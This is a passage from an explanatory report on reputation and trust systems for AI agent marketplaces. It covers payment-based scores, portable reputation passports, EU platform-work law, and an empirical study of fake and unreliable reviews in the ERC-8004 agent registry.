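### Payments as evidence

Reviews are easy to fake, but payments to strangers cost money. *Anduin*, which the payments company Circle published in November 2026, computes scores only from agents' past payments. It uses records from x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web service when requesting it. The researchers collected records of 66.1 million payments from 157 days in 2026. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

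To rate a provider that a buyer has never used, the system checks whether other customers of the buyer's existing providers have paid the new one. Suppose a buyer has spent $4 on a weather service. One of the service's other customers has spent $8 there and $8 on a map service that the buyer has never used, and another has spent $1 on each. The researchers tested three ways of turning these payments into a score for the map service.

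- Plain maximum flow gives it $4, because the buyer's own spending is the limit.
- The second version applies that limit to each customer separately, which gives $4 plus $1, or $5.
- The third multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of customers who have used both services. This raises the limit to $8, and the map service scores $8.

An attacker can move money between its own keys by paying only network fees, but it can't fake a payment from the buyer, and it loses whatever it pays to honest providers. The researchers prove that, under all three versions, a fake provider's score can't exceed what the attacker has paid to the honest providers that the buyer uses, no matter how many fake customers the attacker creates.

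They tested the scores on 813 buyers who later paid an established provider for the first time, checking how often each method had ranked that provider first among an average of 381 candidates. Then they added a fake provider to the real payment records and calculated the least an attacker with unlimited fake customers would have to spend to promote it.

| How the score works | Ranked the buyer's next provider first | Cost of first place with all 813 buyers | Cost of a top-25 place with all 813 |
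|---|---|---|---|
| Counts all customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Adds up spending by customers who share a provider with the buyer | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Counts customers who share a provider with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Maximum flow with the buyer's limit multiplied | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The last version was almost as accurate as counting shared customers and cost 23 times as much to manipulate. Plain maximum flow predicted poorly because it often gave several providers the same top score.

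The $8,259 is 20 per cent of what the 813 buyers had spent over 90 days. An attacker who expected to capture more than a fifth of their future spending could still profit. Reaching first place with only the biggest buyer cost $291, or 2.3 per cent of that buyer's spending. If buyers try several providers, a place in the top 25 may be enough for the attacker.

The proof also assumes that the attacker doesn't run any provider that the buyer already uses. If the thief owned the weather service in the example, fake customers could pay it and the money would go back to the thief. Plain maximum flow would still limit the fake provider to the $4 that the buyer had spent there. The other two versions would have no limit, because they count the $4 again for each additional customer. A principal could exploit this by first selling something cheap, useful and honest to as many buyers as possible.

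A more basic problem is that a payment shows that somebody bought a service, not that they were happy with it. In the payment records, the large advance on job 201 would count as strong evidence in the thief's favour. Repeat purchases are better evidence, and *Anduin* was most accurate when it counted the number of different days on which a customer had paid a provider. But 51 per cent of the buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them, and of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day sample, only 3,656 bought anything in the following 30 days.

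### Limiting the client's loss

The protocol in *AgentValve* (October 2026) uses maximum flow to decide whether to approve a payment. It approves one only if enough unused trust leads from the buyer to the seller, and it reserves that trust until the buyer reports on the result. A good or neutral report releases the reserved trust, and a bad report destroys it.

In the bakery example, a $30 advance to one fake would reserve the whole link between the payroll agent and the fakes. The other 49 fakes could then get nothing from the bakery or from anyone else whose trust ran through that link. Honest agents can therefore never have more at risk with the attacker, in total, than the trust they have extended to the group. In simulations with up to 10,000 fakes, their exposure stayed within this limit.

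An attacker could also use the reservations to harm honest agents, by buying services through chains of them and leaving false complaints that destroy the trust between them. The damage is limited because the attacker must first pay honest sellers and the protocol caps the length of each chain. If a chain can have at most four links, the attacker can destroy at most three dollars of trust between honest agents for every dollar it has paid to honest sellers.

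Approving an ordinary payment costs 4 to 21 cents. That is trivial for a $500 bookkeeping job but 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment, so the protocol would have to approve small purchases in batches or leave them out.

The limit depends on how much trust the attacker has earned, which may be a lot after 200 good jobs. *AgentValve* would stop the attacker from multiplying that trust across fifty keys, but not from using it to commit one theft. Large sums would still require a stake or a separate cap on advances.

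### Sending the evidence instead of the score

These results make it risky for an agent to carry a single score from one marketplace to another. The bakery gives the honest bookkeeping agent a score of $100, but a florist who has never dealt with the payroll agent or the tax agent would give it zero. Each score describes how far one client has reason to trust the agent, so neither is its true score. If the first marketplace replaced these scores with one rating for everyone, such as 4.9 stars, the second marketplace couldn't tell whether the rating came from 200 clients or from one principal with 200 keys.

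A universal rating also makes an attack more rewarding, since the attacker can fool everyone who reads it by inflating it once. When scores depend on who is asking, the attacker has to earn trust near each victim. That is why ranking first for one buyer in *Anduin* costs $291 and ranking first for all 813 costs $8,259.

The bookkeeping agent could instead carry the reports and receipts from its past jobs, each signed by the client who issued it. The second marketplace could then calculate the agent's reputation itself, starting from clients it already trusts. If 15 of the 200 clients also traded there and had good records, their reports would count. Reports from the other 185 would count only if somebody the marketplace trusted had dealt with those clients. The marketplace could still display one convenient score for each agent, as long as other marketplaces didn't treat that score as their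 own.

This requires more information than the agent's own receipts contain. To trace a route from the bakery to the bookkeeping agent, someone must know what the bakery bought from the payroll agent and what the payroll agent bought from the bookkeeping agent. On a public blockchain, anyone can see such payments. Elsewhere, businesses would have to reveal who their suppliers are, and many would refuse.

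It also conflicts with the privacy scheme of giving each person a different pseudonym in every setting. If the bakery has unrelated pseudonyms on the two marketplaces, the second marketplace can't recognise the bakery as a client it trusts, and the bakery's report loses most of its value. The two marketplaces could count as one setting and so use the same pseudonym for the bakery, or the bakery could prove to the second marketplace that both pseudonyms belong to it. Either way, the bakery would give up some privacy to help an agent it once hired.

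### Honest newcomers without connections

A new honest agent looks like a fake because no path of trust leads to it from anyone, so a score that resists Sybil attacks has to give both zero. In Friedman and Resnick's model, newcomers accept poor treatment from veterans for one period and then become veterans themselves, regardless of whom they dealt with. Under a flow-based score, by contrast, an agent could do fifty excellent jobs for fifty isolated clients and still score zero with everyone else.

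Newcomers from the same place may all have this problem. Suppose forty honest bookkeeping agents serve small firms in one country, and only one of those firms trades abroad. To a foreign client, the agents look like one attacker's fake identities, with a single link to everyone else. Nasrulin and colleagues' method would lower the agents' scores for depending on a single intermediary, but would restore them if a few more of the firms began to trade abroad.

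Established providers can also be unrated for some buyers. In *Anduin*, about 9 per cent of the 813 buyers later chose a provider that the system hadn't been able to rate for them, even with 90 days of payment records. All of these providers already had at least two customers. A provider with no customers stays unrated for a buyer until somebody connected to that buyer tries it.

New clients have a similar difficulty. They have never bought anything, so they have no trusted partners to start from, and every agent scores zero, including the best ones. *Anduin* suggests giving new buyers a list of approved providers for their first purchases. This is a reasonable start, but whoever writes the list decides which providers get the easiest business.

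*AgentValve* lets a new seller get its first link by paying one of several trusted agents that the system's designers choose at the start. The payment works like an entry fee and has the same drawback for poor beginners. The trusted agents also become gatekeepers, and if one sold links carelessly, the attacker's fake identities could gain as much trust as those links carried.

A marketplace could reserve some small jobs for agents without a score and hand them out at random. Seuken and Parkes assume something like this in their model, where members who don't yet trust anyone choose at random among those asking for help. They note that if new identities were free, an attacker could create any number of them, collect a little help with each and disappear. The fakes would also crowd out honest beginners. If 50 beginners and 5,000 fakes entered the draw, the beginners would get about 1 per cent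 of the jobs. A once-per-person pseudonym would solve this problem, because each principal could enter only once.

Beginners can also reduce how much trust they need. Seuken and Parkes mention that strangers on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, can swap small pieces of a file at the same time, so that neither risks much. A new bookkeeping agent could likewise hand over one month of accounts and collect payment before starting the next. The client would never risk more than one month's fee, and each completed month would add to the agent's first real link.

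## Carrying a record from one platform to another

Before the theft, the bookkeeping agent could have used its record of 200 good jobs to win clients on a second marketplace. That marketplace would have needed a way to check the record without having seen any of the work.

*ATEP* (Stone, 2026) proposes the Agent Trust and Execution Passport, a format for such records. Stone works for SwarmSync.AI, an agent marketplace that would benefit if others adopted its format. The proposal is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Nobody has to follow it, and it is a working draft that expires in March 2027.

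### How a second marketplace checks the record

With a passport of this kind, the record could travel as follows.

1. After each job, the first marketplace recalculates the agent's passport from its own logs. The passport shows how many jobs the agent has started, completed and failed, what kinds of work it has done, and its trust tier.
2. The marketplace signs the passport with its private key. It can also package the passport as a verifiable credential that names the marketplace's DID as the issuer.
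3. The principal stores the passport and presents it to the second marketplace.
4. The second marketplace looks up the first one's public key and checks the signature.
5. It asks the agent to sign a random number with the key listed in the passport. Without this step, anyone who had copied the passport could present it.
6. It checks that the passport is recent and that the first marketplace hasn't withdrawn it.
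7. It decides how much the record is worth.

DIDs help with the two key checks. As Xu (2026) explains in *The Agent Economy*, each DID has a document that lists its holder's public keys. If the marketplace replaces its key, it can update the document and keep the same DID.

A valid signature proves that the first marketplace issued the passport and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the jobs took place. A dishonest marketplace could add false entries to its own logs, although Stone says that nobody can manually inflate a passport because platforms must calculate it from logs that accept only additions. Stone sensibly advises the second marketplace to treat imported figures as advisory, and allows it to require a trial period, such as five local jobs, before it honours an imported tier.

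Stone also recommends accepting only passports updated within the last 24 hours, so that an agent can't keep showing one from before its record got worse. However, the first marketplace has to update a passport only after certain events, mainly when the agent finishes a job there. An agent that left a week ago may therefore have an out-of-date passport and depend on the first marketplace agreeing to renew it.

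The trust tiers are a poor guide to an agent's conduct. By default, an agent reaches the second-highest tier after 50 jobs if it has a cryptographic key, and the highest after 200 jobs and a manual review. Failed jobs count towards these totals, so an agent with a key that fails all 50 could still reach the second-highest tier. An agent's tier also never falls automatically. Stone says this prevents agents from gaming the system by deleting bad sessions, but deleting sessions from the logs is already forbidden.

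Suppose the bookkeeping agent was in the top tier before job 201. After the theft, it would stay there until an administrator demoted it. Its success rate would still be above 99 per cent, which is enough for a badge labelled "Near-Perfect". Stone suggests that marketplaces could hold as little as half the payment in escrow for agents in this tier. The second marketplace would do better to ignore the tier and judge the agent by its job counts, which Stone allows.

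### Leaving out bad ratings

A signature stops an agent from changing a credential, but the agent can still choose not to show it. Suppose an agent completed all 200 of its jobs on marketplace A and 20 out of 50 on marketplace B. ATEP lets an aggregator merge passports from several platforms, and a passport merged from these two would show 220 successes out of 250, or 88 per cent. But the draft doesn't require a merged passport to include every platform, so the agent could present A's passport alone and show 100 per cent.

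Sellers of illegal drugs online have had the same choice. Like many agents, they were known to their customers only by a pseudonym. Ladegaard's *Open Secrecy* describes how, after the FBI shut down the Silk Road market in October 2013, sellers adopted a new way of verifying identities that let them move to other markets in large numbers. *The role of contextual and contentual signals for online trust* (Corten, Kas and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 7,593 vendor accounts on three such markets, which found that migrating sellers benefited from their earlier ratings. The sellers who moved under their old identity were mainly the successful ones.

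There are three main ways to reveal bad ratings. The simplest is a status check, in which the second marketplace asks the first whether a credential is still valid, or looks it up in a published list of cancelled ones. After the theft, the first marketplace could cancel the agent's passport. A status check works only for credentials that the agent presents.

The first marketplace could also number the receipts. If the agent presents receipts 1 to 200 and the first marketplace confirms that it has issued 201, one is missing. Each receipt could also contain a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that removing a receipt from the middle would break the chain. But removing the last receipt, which in this case is the one for the theft, leaves no gap. The second marketplace therefore needs an up-to-date count from the first.

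The third is a public log where marketplaces record complaints under an agent's identifier and the agent can't remove them. Xu proposes "negative credentials" for this purpose, signed statements of misbehaviour that would have lasting consequences for an agent's reputation. But Xu would also let every agent create its own DID as soon as it starts running, so an agent could escape its negative credentials by creating a new DID.

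| Method | Theft on marketplace A | Bad record on marketplace B, which the agent never mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses what to show | Hidden | Hidden |
| Status check with A | Visible once A cancels the credential | Hidden |
| Numbered receipts and a current count from A | Visible as a missing receipt | Hidden |
| Public log that A and B both use | Visible | Visible if the agent used the same identifier on both |

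Whoever runs the log could also delete entries. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *AgentReputation* that signatures don't prevent this, because they only show who wrote an entry. They propose storing fingerprints of the evidence on a blockchain, so that no single party could erase them. This protects only complaints that somebody has recorded. If marketplace B never enters the 30 failures, perhaps to avoid embarrassment, the log will look complete without them.

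### Comparing different kinds of work

Even a complete record may not be much help in predicting how well an agent will do its next job. Chishti and colleagues give the example of a client who needs a security audit of software that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 per cent success rate, according to automated tests. Another has done 50 debugging tasks with 88 per cent success and 30 security audits with 85 per cent success, according to human experts. The first agent would probably rank higher on a single score, although only the second has shown it can do security audits.

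Chishti and colleagues would give each agent a separate "reputation card" for each type of task. Each result would include how strictly somebody had checked it, and an expert's attempt to break the software would count for more than an automated test. For the audit, the client would ignore both agents' debugging records. If the first agent had also done ten audits, but only automated scanners had checked them, the client could reject the agent or ask for a larger deposit.

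Separate cards leave less evidence on each one. If the second agent's 30 audits are a fair sample of its work, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 68 to 94 per cent. Even an experienced agent also starts each new card with no record in that type of work, so very narrow categories would bring back much of the cold-start problem that portable records are supposed to solve.

Agents can also improve their scores within a category by choosing easy jobs, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns. Suppose one bookkeeping agent takes 95 easy jobs and 5 hard ones. It succeeds in 98 per cent of the easy jobs and 60 per cent of the hard ones, so its overall score is about 96 per cent. A better agent takes 20 easy jobs and 80 hard ones. It succeeds in 99 per cent of the easy jobs and 85 per cent of the hard ones, but its overall score is about 88 per cent. A second marketplace that receives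 only the totals will rank the worse agent higher.

To correct for this, marketplaces would need a common way to describe how hard a job was and how they checked the work. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard vocabulary for describing checks and that the strength of a check is hard to measure. They also warn that agents could collude with the people or programs checking them, and suggest assigning checkers at random. Their framework is a design that they haven't tested on a real marketplace.

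The second marketplace could instead test the agent. In *Skillsets on the Chain* (2026), before a register lists a newcomer, a verifying agent runs the newcomer's model in an isolated environment and compares the results with the newcomer's claims. This avoids relying on another platform's ratings, but an agent can do well on a known test without being good at the work, so the tasks have to keep changing. A test also can't show whether the principal will steal a client's money.

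### Scores from a lax marketplace

Some differences between platforms' scores are only differences in rating habits. Corten and colleagues note that Uber treats five stars as the normal rating for a ride, while on Airbnb three stars means "ok" and five means "amazing". A marketplace could adjust for such habits by comparing the records of agents that have worked on both platforms. If agents that succeed in 98 per cent of their jobs on the other platform succeed in 80 per cent on its own, it could treat an imported success rate of 98 per cent as 80 per cent.

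This adjustment doesn't work against fraud. If a marketplace checks nothing and charges 10 cents a job, a thief can hire his own agent there 200 times and get back everything except the fees, so a perfect record costs him $20. The record is worth little on that marketplace if its clients offer only tiny jobs.

Suppose a strict marketplace accepts the record at face value. Clients there pay advances of $5,000, and newcomers normally pay dues of $1,000 by accepting lower fees. The thief can now become a trusted agent for $20 instead of $1,000, even though the marketplace checks its own reviews as carefully as before. Combining an ERC-8004 agent's scores from several blockchains carries a similar risk.

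The strict marketplace's decision also gives the lax one a reason to stay lax, because agents will now pay it for records they can use elsewhere. Hesse, Teubner and Adam (*In Stars We Trust*, 2021) warn that portable ratings could spread fake reviews faster and further. They suggest that platforms accept ratings only from others they have carefully chosen. That is probably the best defence, but it puts honest new marketplaces at a disadvantage, because agents will prefer to work where they can earn a record that others accept.

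As a useful safeguard, ATEP requires each platform to calculate its passports only from its own logs, so the strict marketplace can't pass on the lax one's numbers under its own signature. But merged passports weight each platform's success rate by its number of jobs. An agent with 1,000 perfect jobs on the lax marketplace and 20 successes out of 50 on the strict one would have a merged rate of 97 per cent.

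### The cost of staying put

If marketplaces refuse all imported records, honest agents have to build a new record on each one they join. Under the terms above, an agent that joined five marketplaces would earn $5,000 less in fees before all of them trusted it.

These costs also give an established marketplace power over the agents already on it. Suppose the marketplace raises its commission by $1 a job. An agent that does 500 jobs a year would need two years to recover the $1,000 cost of moving to a cheaper competitor, so it will probably stay. Economists call this *lock-in*. Tran Nhat, Thäter and Teubner (2024), in *The duality of reputation portability*, argue that lock-in weakens human workers' bargaining position and reduces competition between platforms.

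Established platforms therefore have little reason to let users take their records elsewhere, while smaller platforms are often happy to accept records from other sites. According to Hesse and colleagues, Amazon let users import their eBay ratings in the 1990s until eBay threatened legal action, claiming that it owned the ratings. The smaller shopping sites Bonanza and TrueGether later let sellers import ratings from both eBay and Amazon.

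Portable records favor established sellers, who can take their reputations to a new platform and compete there with beginners who have none. This imbalance could be worse with agents, because a principal can run enough copies of a popular agent to serve every client.

### Experiments with imported ratings

Most of the evidence about imported ratings concerns human workers and hosts. Tran Nhat and colleagues asked 239 people to choose one of four freelancers to program a mobile app, on one of two fictional marketplaces. All the freelancers had local ratings, and in half the versions, two of them also had ratings from the other marketplace. More imported ratings made a freelancer more likely to be chosen, but an imported rating had about 35 per cent of the effect of a local one.

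Imported ratings still favour people who are already popular, even when each counts for 35 per cent of a local one. One freelancer had 124 local ratings and, in the version with imports, another 1,475 from elsewhere. At that weight, the imported ratings would count for as much as about 516 local ones, or four times the freelancer's local record.

Corten and colleagues tested whether the type of work mattered. They emailed 9,663 past clients of five Dutch platforms for jobs such as cleaning and babysitting, and got 180 usable responses. Each client saw the profile of one invented worker and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to hire that person.

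| Ratings on the profile | Average likelihood of hiring |
|---|---|
| None | 2.97 |
| Imported, for a different job | 3.38 |
| Imported, for the same job | 4.32 |
| Local, for the same job | 4.79 |
| Local and imported, both for the same job | 4.86 |

Imported ratings seemed to help only when they came from the same type of job and the worker had no local ratings. Each of these groups had only 19 to 32 people, and the response rate was about 2 per cent, so the exact averages are uncertain. The pattern supports Chishti and colleagues' case for separate cards. An earlier experiment, *Unlocking Online Reputation* (Teubner, Adam and Hawlitschek, 2019), also found that imported ratings worked better when the two platforms were similar. Tran Nhat and colleagues report that, in this experiment, importing even a high eBay rating to Uber could lower trust.

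In the experiment by Hesse and colleagues, 493 people judged a host on a fictional accommodation site. The host had a local rating, an imported rating, both or neither. The table shows the level of trust in the host predicted by the researchers' fitted equations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Imported rating | No local rating | 3 stars locally | 4 stars locally | 5 stars locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
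| None | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 3 stars | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 4 stars | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 5 stars | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

A host without a local rating gained by importing any rating above about 2.9 stars. A host with five stars locally gained only if the imported rating was above about 4.6, so they would do better to hide a four-star rating from elsewhere. The omission problem therefore affects respectable hosts as well as cheats.

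The results also show how portable ratings can encourage whitewashing. A host with three stars locally and five stars elsewhere has a trust score of 0.50. The host can raise it to 0.60 by closing the account, opening a new one and importing the five stars again. Without imports, starting again was worthwhile only for hosts with fewer than about 2.75 stars, but a five-star import raised that threshold to about four. Only 24 people saw the host without any ratings, and Hesse and colleagues caution against applying the exact thresholds to other platforms.

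An agent could use the same trick after a theft if its passport from another marketplace was still clean. To prevent this, a marketplace could refuse any passport that a banned account had already used. It could also report the theft to the marketplace that issued the passport, which would then have to decide whether to believe the report. Neither measure would stop a principal with several good passports from using a different one.

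There is less evidence from real markets. Corten and colleagues cite a study of 4,506 sellers on Bonanza that found no clear effect from imported ratings. The experiments also measured whether people trusted imported ratings, not whether those ratings predicted good work. An agent choosing a supplier might weigh imported ratings quite differently from a person.

### What EU law covers

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to a company and move it to another. Ratings come from customers, however, and Tran Nhat and colleagues conclude that Article 20 doesn't cover them.

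Article 9 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), gives people who work through platforms a right to move the data that a platform's automated systems generate about their work, including ratings and reviews. The platform must provide free tools for this and, if the worker asks, send the data directly to a third party. According to the directive's preamble, that third party can be another platform.

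The directive doesn't require the second platform to give imported ratings any weight, or workers to export their bad ratings along with their good ones. It also excludes services whose main purpose is sharing assets or letting non-professionals resell goods, so it probably doesn't cover hosts like those in Hesse and colleagues' experiment or people who occasionally sell things on eBay.

The directive also needs national laws to put it into effect, but only four EU countries met the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists them as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

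None of this gives an AI agent a right to its record. The directive covers work that individuals perform, and neither an agent nor a company that runs agents is an individual in law. A marketplace where software does all the work therefore seems to fall outside the directive.

A freelancer who uses an agent to do jobs under the freelancer's own name is a harder case. The client contracts with the freelancer and rates the freelancer's service, but a court would have to decide whether the freelancer performed the work. If the freelancer could be identified from the agent's ratings, the ratings might be personal data under the GDPR, but Article 20 would still cover only the data the freelancer provided.

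For most agents, then, a record can move only if the marketplace that holds it agrees. Lawmakers could extend the directive's right to principals, but the right as written for workers would let a principal export an agent's good ratings and leave the bad ones behind. A rule for agents could instead require the marketplace to send the whole record whenever a principal asked for any part of it. A principal could still hide a bad record by never asking for it, so the second marketplace would also need to know where else the agent had worked.

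## What a live registry of agents shows

If every marketplace filed its ratings in one public register, an agent that kept its identifier couldn't hide its bad ratings, and no marketplace could withhold the agent's record. ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard that represents agents as tradable tokens, tests this idea on a large scale. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) traces the standard to an August 2025 proposal by staff at MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. The standard went live on 29 January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and almost anyone can rate it.

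For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected all 173,473 registrations and 155,300 reviews made up to 13 May 2026 on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, a cheaper network connected to Ethereum. They concluded that the resulting scores were not a safe basis for deciding whom to trust.

### What the registry stores

The standard has three registries, and each chain runs its own copy of them.

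The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a token that shows who owns it. It also stores a link to a registration file, which may be hosted on an ordinary website. The file contains the agent's name and description, the addresses where others can reach it, and any claimed registrations on other chains. An owner can register an agent without this link and may never add one.

Each review in the Reputation Registry consists of the reviewer's address, a number, and up to two tags, such as "quality" or "uptime". The reviewer can also add a link to a file with details of the job or proof of payment. Withdrawn reviews stay visible but are marked as such. Anyone can reply to a review, so an agent could show that it had refunded an unhappy client.

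The Validation Registry would record independent checks of an agent's work, such as rerunning the same job. Xiong and colleagues found no live copy of it on the three chains, so scores are based only on reviews. Singh reports that the developers had withdrawn it for rework and that it was still missing from the official release in September 2026.

The registry's only rule against self-rating bars an agent's owner, and any operators the owner has authorised, from reviewing the agent. The rule compares only addresses, so the bookkeeping thief could create a second wallet, put a few cents in it and post a glowing review from there.

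As a further safeguard, Ethereum's first draft required an agent to authorise each client before the client could leave feedback. A later draft kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but the live version has neither restriction. Authorisation wouldn't have stopped the thief, who could have authorised his own fake clients, and it might have let agents turn away clients who seemed likely to complain. But it would have made it harder for people who had never hired an agent to attack its score.

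### Mostly empty registrations

The number of registrations gives a poor idea of how many agents are open for business.

| Chain | Registrations | No link to a file | Valid file and a declared service | Reviews | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 53% | 3% | 3,058 | 618 |
| BSC | 90,145 | 9% | 4% | 29,444 | 76 |
| Base | 50,985 | 37% | 15% | 122,798 | 3,073 |

Only about 12,000 agents, or 7 per cent, had a valid registration file that declared at least one service, and a declaration doesn't prove that the service worked. On BSC most agents had valid files, but tens of thousands of them shared the same one-line description of a trading agent. When Xiong and colleagues also looked for signs that owners had maintained their agents after setup, 0.9 per cent of registrations across the three chains passed.

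Many registrations came in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 48 per cent of the agents, and 1 per cent of wallets owned 58.5 per cent of them. Some concentration is innocent. An account associated with the Nookplot platform received 6,975 identities on Base and passed nearly all of them to separate addresses. Reserving an identity for later isn't misconduct either, although an idle registration grows older and could later serve as a spare identity for a principal who needs a fresh start.

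Two other studies of Ethereum found similar results. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents registered there, using data up to 9 April. Of these, 67 had a declared service and 628 had any feedback, and a single client had written 66 per cent of that feedback. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David) reports that about 95 per cent of agents still had no reviews by 9 June. Only 35 had reviews from more than four clients, and agents rarely rated one another.

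Readers of OB-David's post pointed out that agents may do plenty of work that never reaches the blockchain. OB-David agreed that this was a limitation, particularly on Ethereum, where fees are high. An empty record is therefore weak evidence that nobody uses the agent, but it also doesn't help a stranger decide whether to hire it. Registrations have kept growing, and *AgentValve* counts more than 550,000 across blockchain-based agent markets by October 2026.

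### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an agent's average score must meet to be reliable when others may be trying to cheat.

1. The reviews measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. A few dishonest reviews can't move the score far.
3. Each review reflects a real dealing that others can verify.
4. Manipulating the score costs more than the manipulator can gain.

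The registry met none of them.

The scales differ because the designers left the number open so that it could represent a rating, a response time or an amount of money. On Base, 732 entries tagged "revenues" average about 1,640, which can't be meaningfully compared with a rating out of 100. Sorting by tag only partly solves this, because nobody has defined a scale for each tag. On Ethereum, entries tagged "review" mix scores out of 5 with scores out of 100. An agent with 5 out of 5 from one client and 90 out of 100 from another would average 47.5 and look mediocre.

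A single dishonest review can also shift a plain average almost without limit, because the registry accepts any number between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸. If an agent has n reviews with an average of m, an attacker can move the average to τ by submitting one review with the value (n + 1)τ − nm, provided that value is within the registry's range.

1. The existing reviews add up to n × m.
2. After one more review with the value v, the average is (nm + v)/(n + 1).
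3. Setting this equal to τ gives v = (n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-reviewed agent in the data had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, which add up to about 155,000. To bring its average down to zero, an attacker needs one review of about −155,000. One review can also raise an average. If the thief's agent had ten reviews averaging 20, a review of 845 would raise its average to 95. Collecting more honest reviews doesn't protect an agent, because the attacker can enter a bigger number. An agent would need at least 10³⁶ reviews before the attacker reached the registry's limit on review values.

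Capping every review at 100 would stop this trick. To raise an agent with n reviews averaging m to a target of τ, the attacker would then need n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) perfect reviews, rounded up. An agent with ten reviews averaging 80 would need ten perfect ones to reach 90. But few agents have that many reviews. Rated agents average two on Ethereum, about four on Base and seven on BSC. Among tags that seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100, Xiong and colleagues found that one perfect review was enough to bring the median agent to 90 on every chain, and that between 68 and 88 per cent of agents, depending on the chain, needed five or fewer.

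Few reviews include evidence of a real transaction. On each chain, between 98.7 and 100 per cent of them cited neither a payment nor a task. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers on Base had ever made the type of payment that x402 uses, in the digital dollar USDC. The rest may have paid for work in some other way, but nobody can confirm that from these records.

The median fee for posting a review was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. Even with scores capped between 0 and 100, lowering the most-reviewed agent's score below 90 would take 171 reviews of zero, which would cost about 46 cents on Base. Xiong and colleagues compared the fee with the traceable payments that agents on Base had received. Among agents with any such income, the median was 70 cents, or 259 times the cost of a fake review. Past income is only a rough guide to what a cheat could steal. The low median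 also shows that little money was moving through most of these agents, so the registry has yet to face the kind of attack that large sums would attract.

### Reviewers with a shared funder

A new wallet can't normally post a review until somebody sends it the chain's own currency to pay the fee. Xiong and colleagues looked up who had first funded each reviewer's wallet, then who had first funded that sender, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose money came from the same original source, even across chains, and flagged them as Sybils.

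| Chain | Reviewers flagged | Reviews they wrote | Rated agents with no other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BSC | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

Without the flagged reviewers, 28,425 of the 34,461 rated agents would have no valid feedback left.

Some of the groups behaved suspiciously. On BSC, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 reviews, about three-quarters of the chain's total, and these covered just 312 agents. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one then became inactive. The operator funded them through a smart contract (a program on the blockchain). The main test doesn't count contracts as funders, so it probably misses some coordinated reviewers.

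It probably also catches some innocent reviewers, because Xiong and colleagues don't describe any step for excluding the shared wallets of exchanges. A marketplace that gave each new client a few cents for fees would make all its clients look like one person. The percentages are better read as the share of reviewers worth checking than as the share who are fake.

The reviews with proof of payment show how hard it is to tell fake reviewers from real customers. On Base, 92.6 per cent of them came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for reviews without any evidence. When Xiong and colleagues traced 669 of the payment references, each led to a real transaction, so more than 600 of the flagged reviews cite a genuine payment. All but one of the payments had gone to a single escrow service. Xiong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the proof is worthless, since the registry doesn't check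 it and a reviewer can enter anything. Some principals may have hired their own agents through the escrow service, which would cost them only the fees. The reviewers may also have been real customers whose wallets one platform had set up.

The flagged feedback on Ethereum mostly looks like an attempt to deceive clients, but the flagged feedback on BSC and Base looks less like one. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews on Ethereum raised the score by a median of 11 points, and by 15.9 points if the agent had a valid file and a service to sell. They lowered scores on BSC by a median of 9.1 points and hardly changed them on Base. About 11,800 of the rated agents on Base had no link to a registration file. Clients couldn't have learned from the registry what these agents did or how to hire them, so a thief would gain nothing by promoting them. Xiong and colleagues suspect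 automated seeding, in which software works through long lists of agents and rates them all in the same way.

### Separate scores on separate chains

Each chain's registry keeps its own reviews, so an agent that moves from Base to Ethereum starts again with none. Only 629 agents, or 0.4 per cent, claimed to be registered on two or more chains.

Xiong and colleagues compared the scores of agents that had reviews on two blockchains. The correlation was 0.05 for the 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, and 0.14 for the 28 rated on both Ethereum and Base, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Neither correlation was statistically significant, so a good score on one chain was not a useful guide to the score on another.

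The result may reflect the scores more than the agents. On BSC, nearly all of the 159 agents scored between 90 and 100, which leaves little variation to compare. Mixed scales and fake reviews would also hide any real consistency in how well an agent worked. The links between chains are unverified claims, so some pairs may not be the same agent. The result is therefore poor evidence against portable reputation in general.

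The registry evidence weakens the case for combining these particular scores. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would give each agent one identity and one aggregated score across more than 23 chains. Xiong and colleagues want reliable reviews on each chain and verified links between chains before scores are combined, because otherwise manipulation on the weakest chain would spread to the rest. A lax marketplace poses the same problem, and here a fake review costs a quarter of a cent.

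### Leaving the filtering to readers

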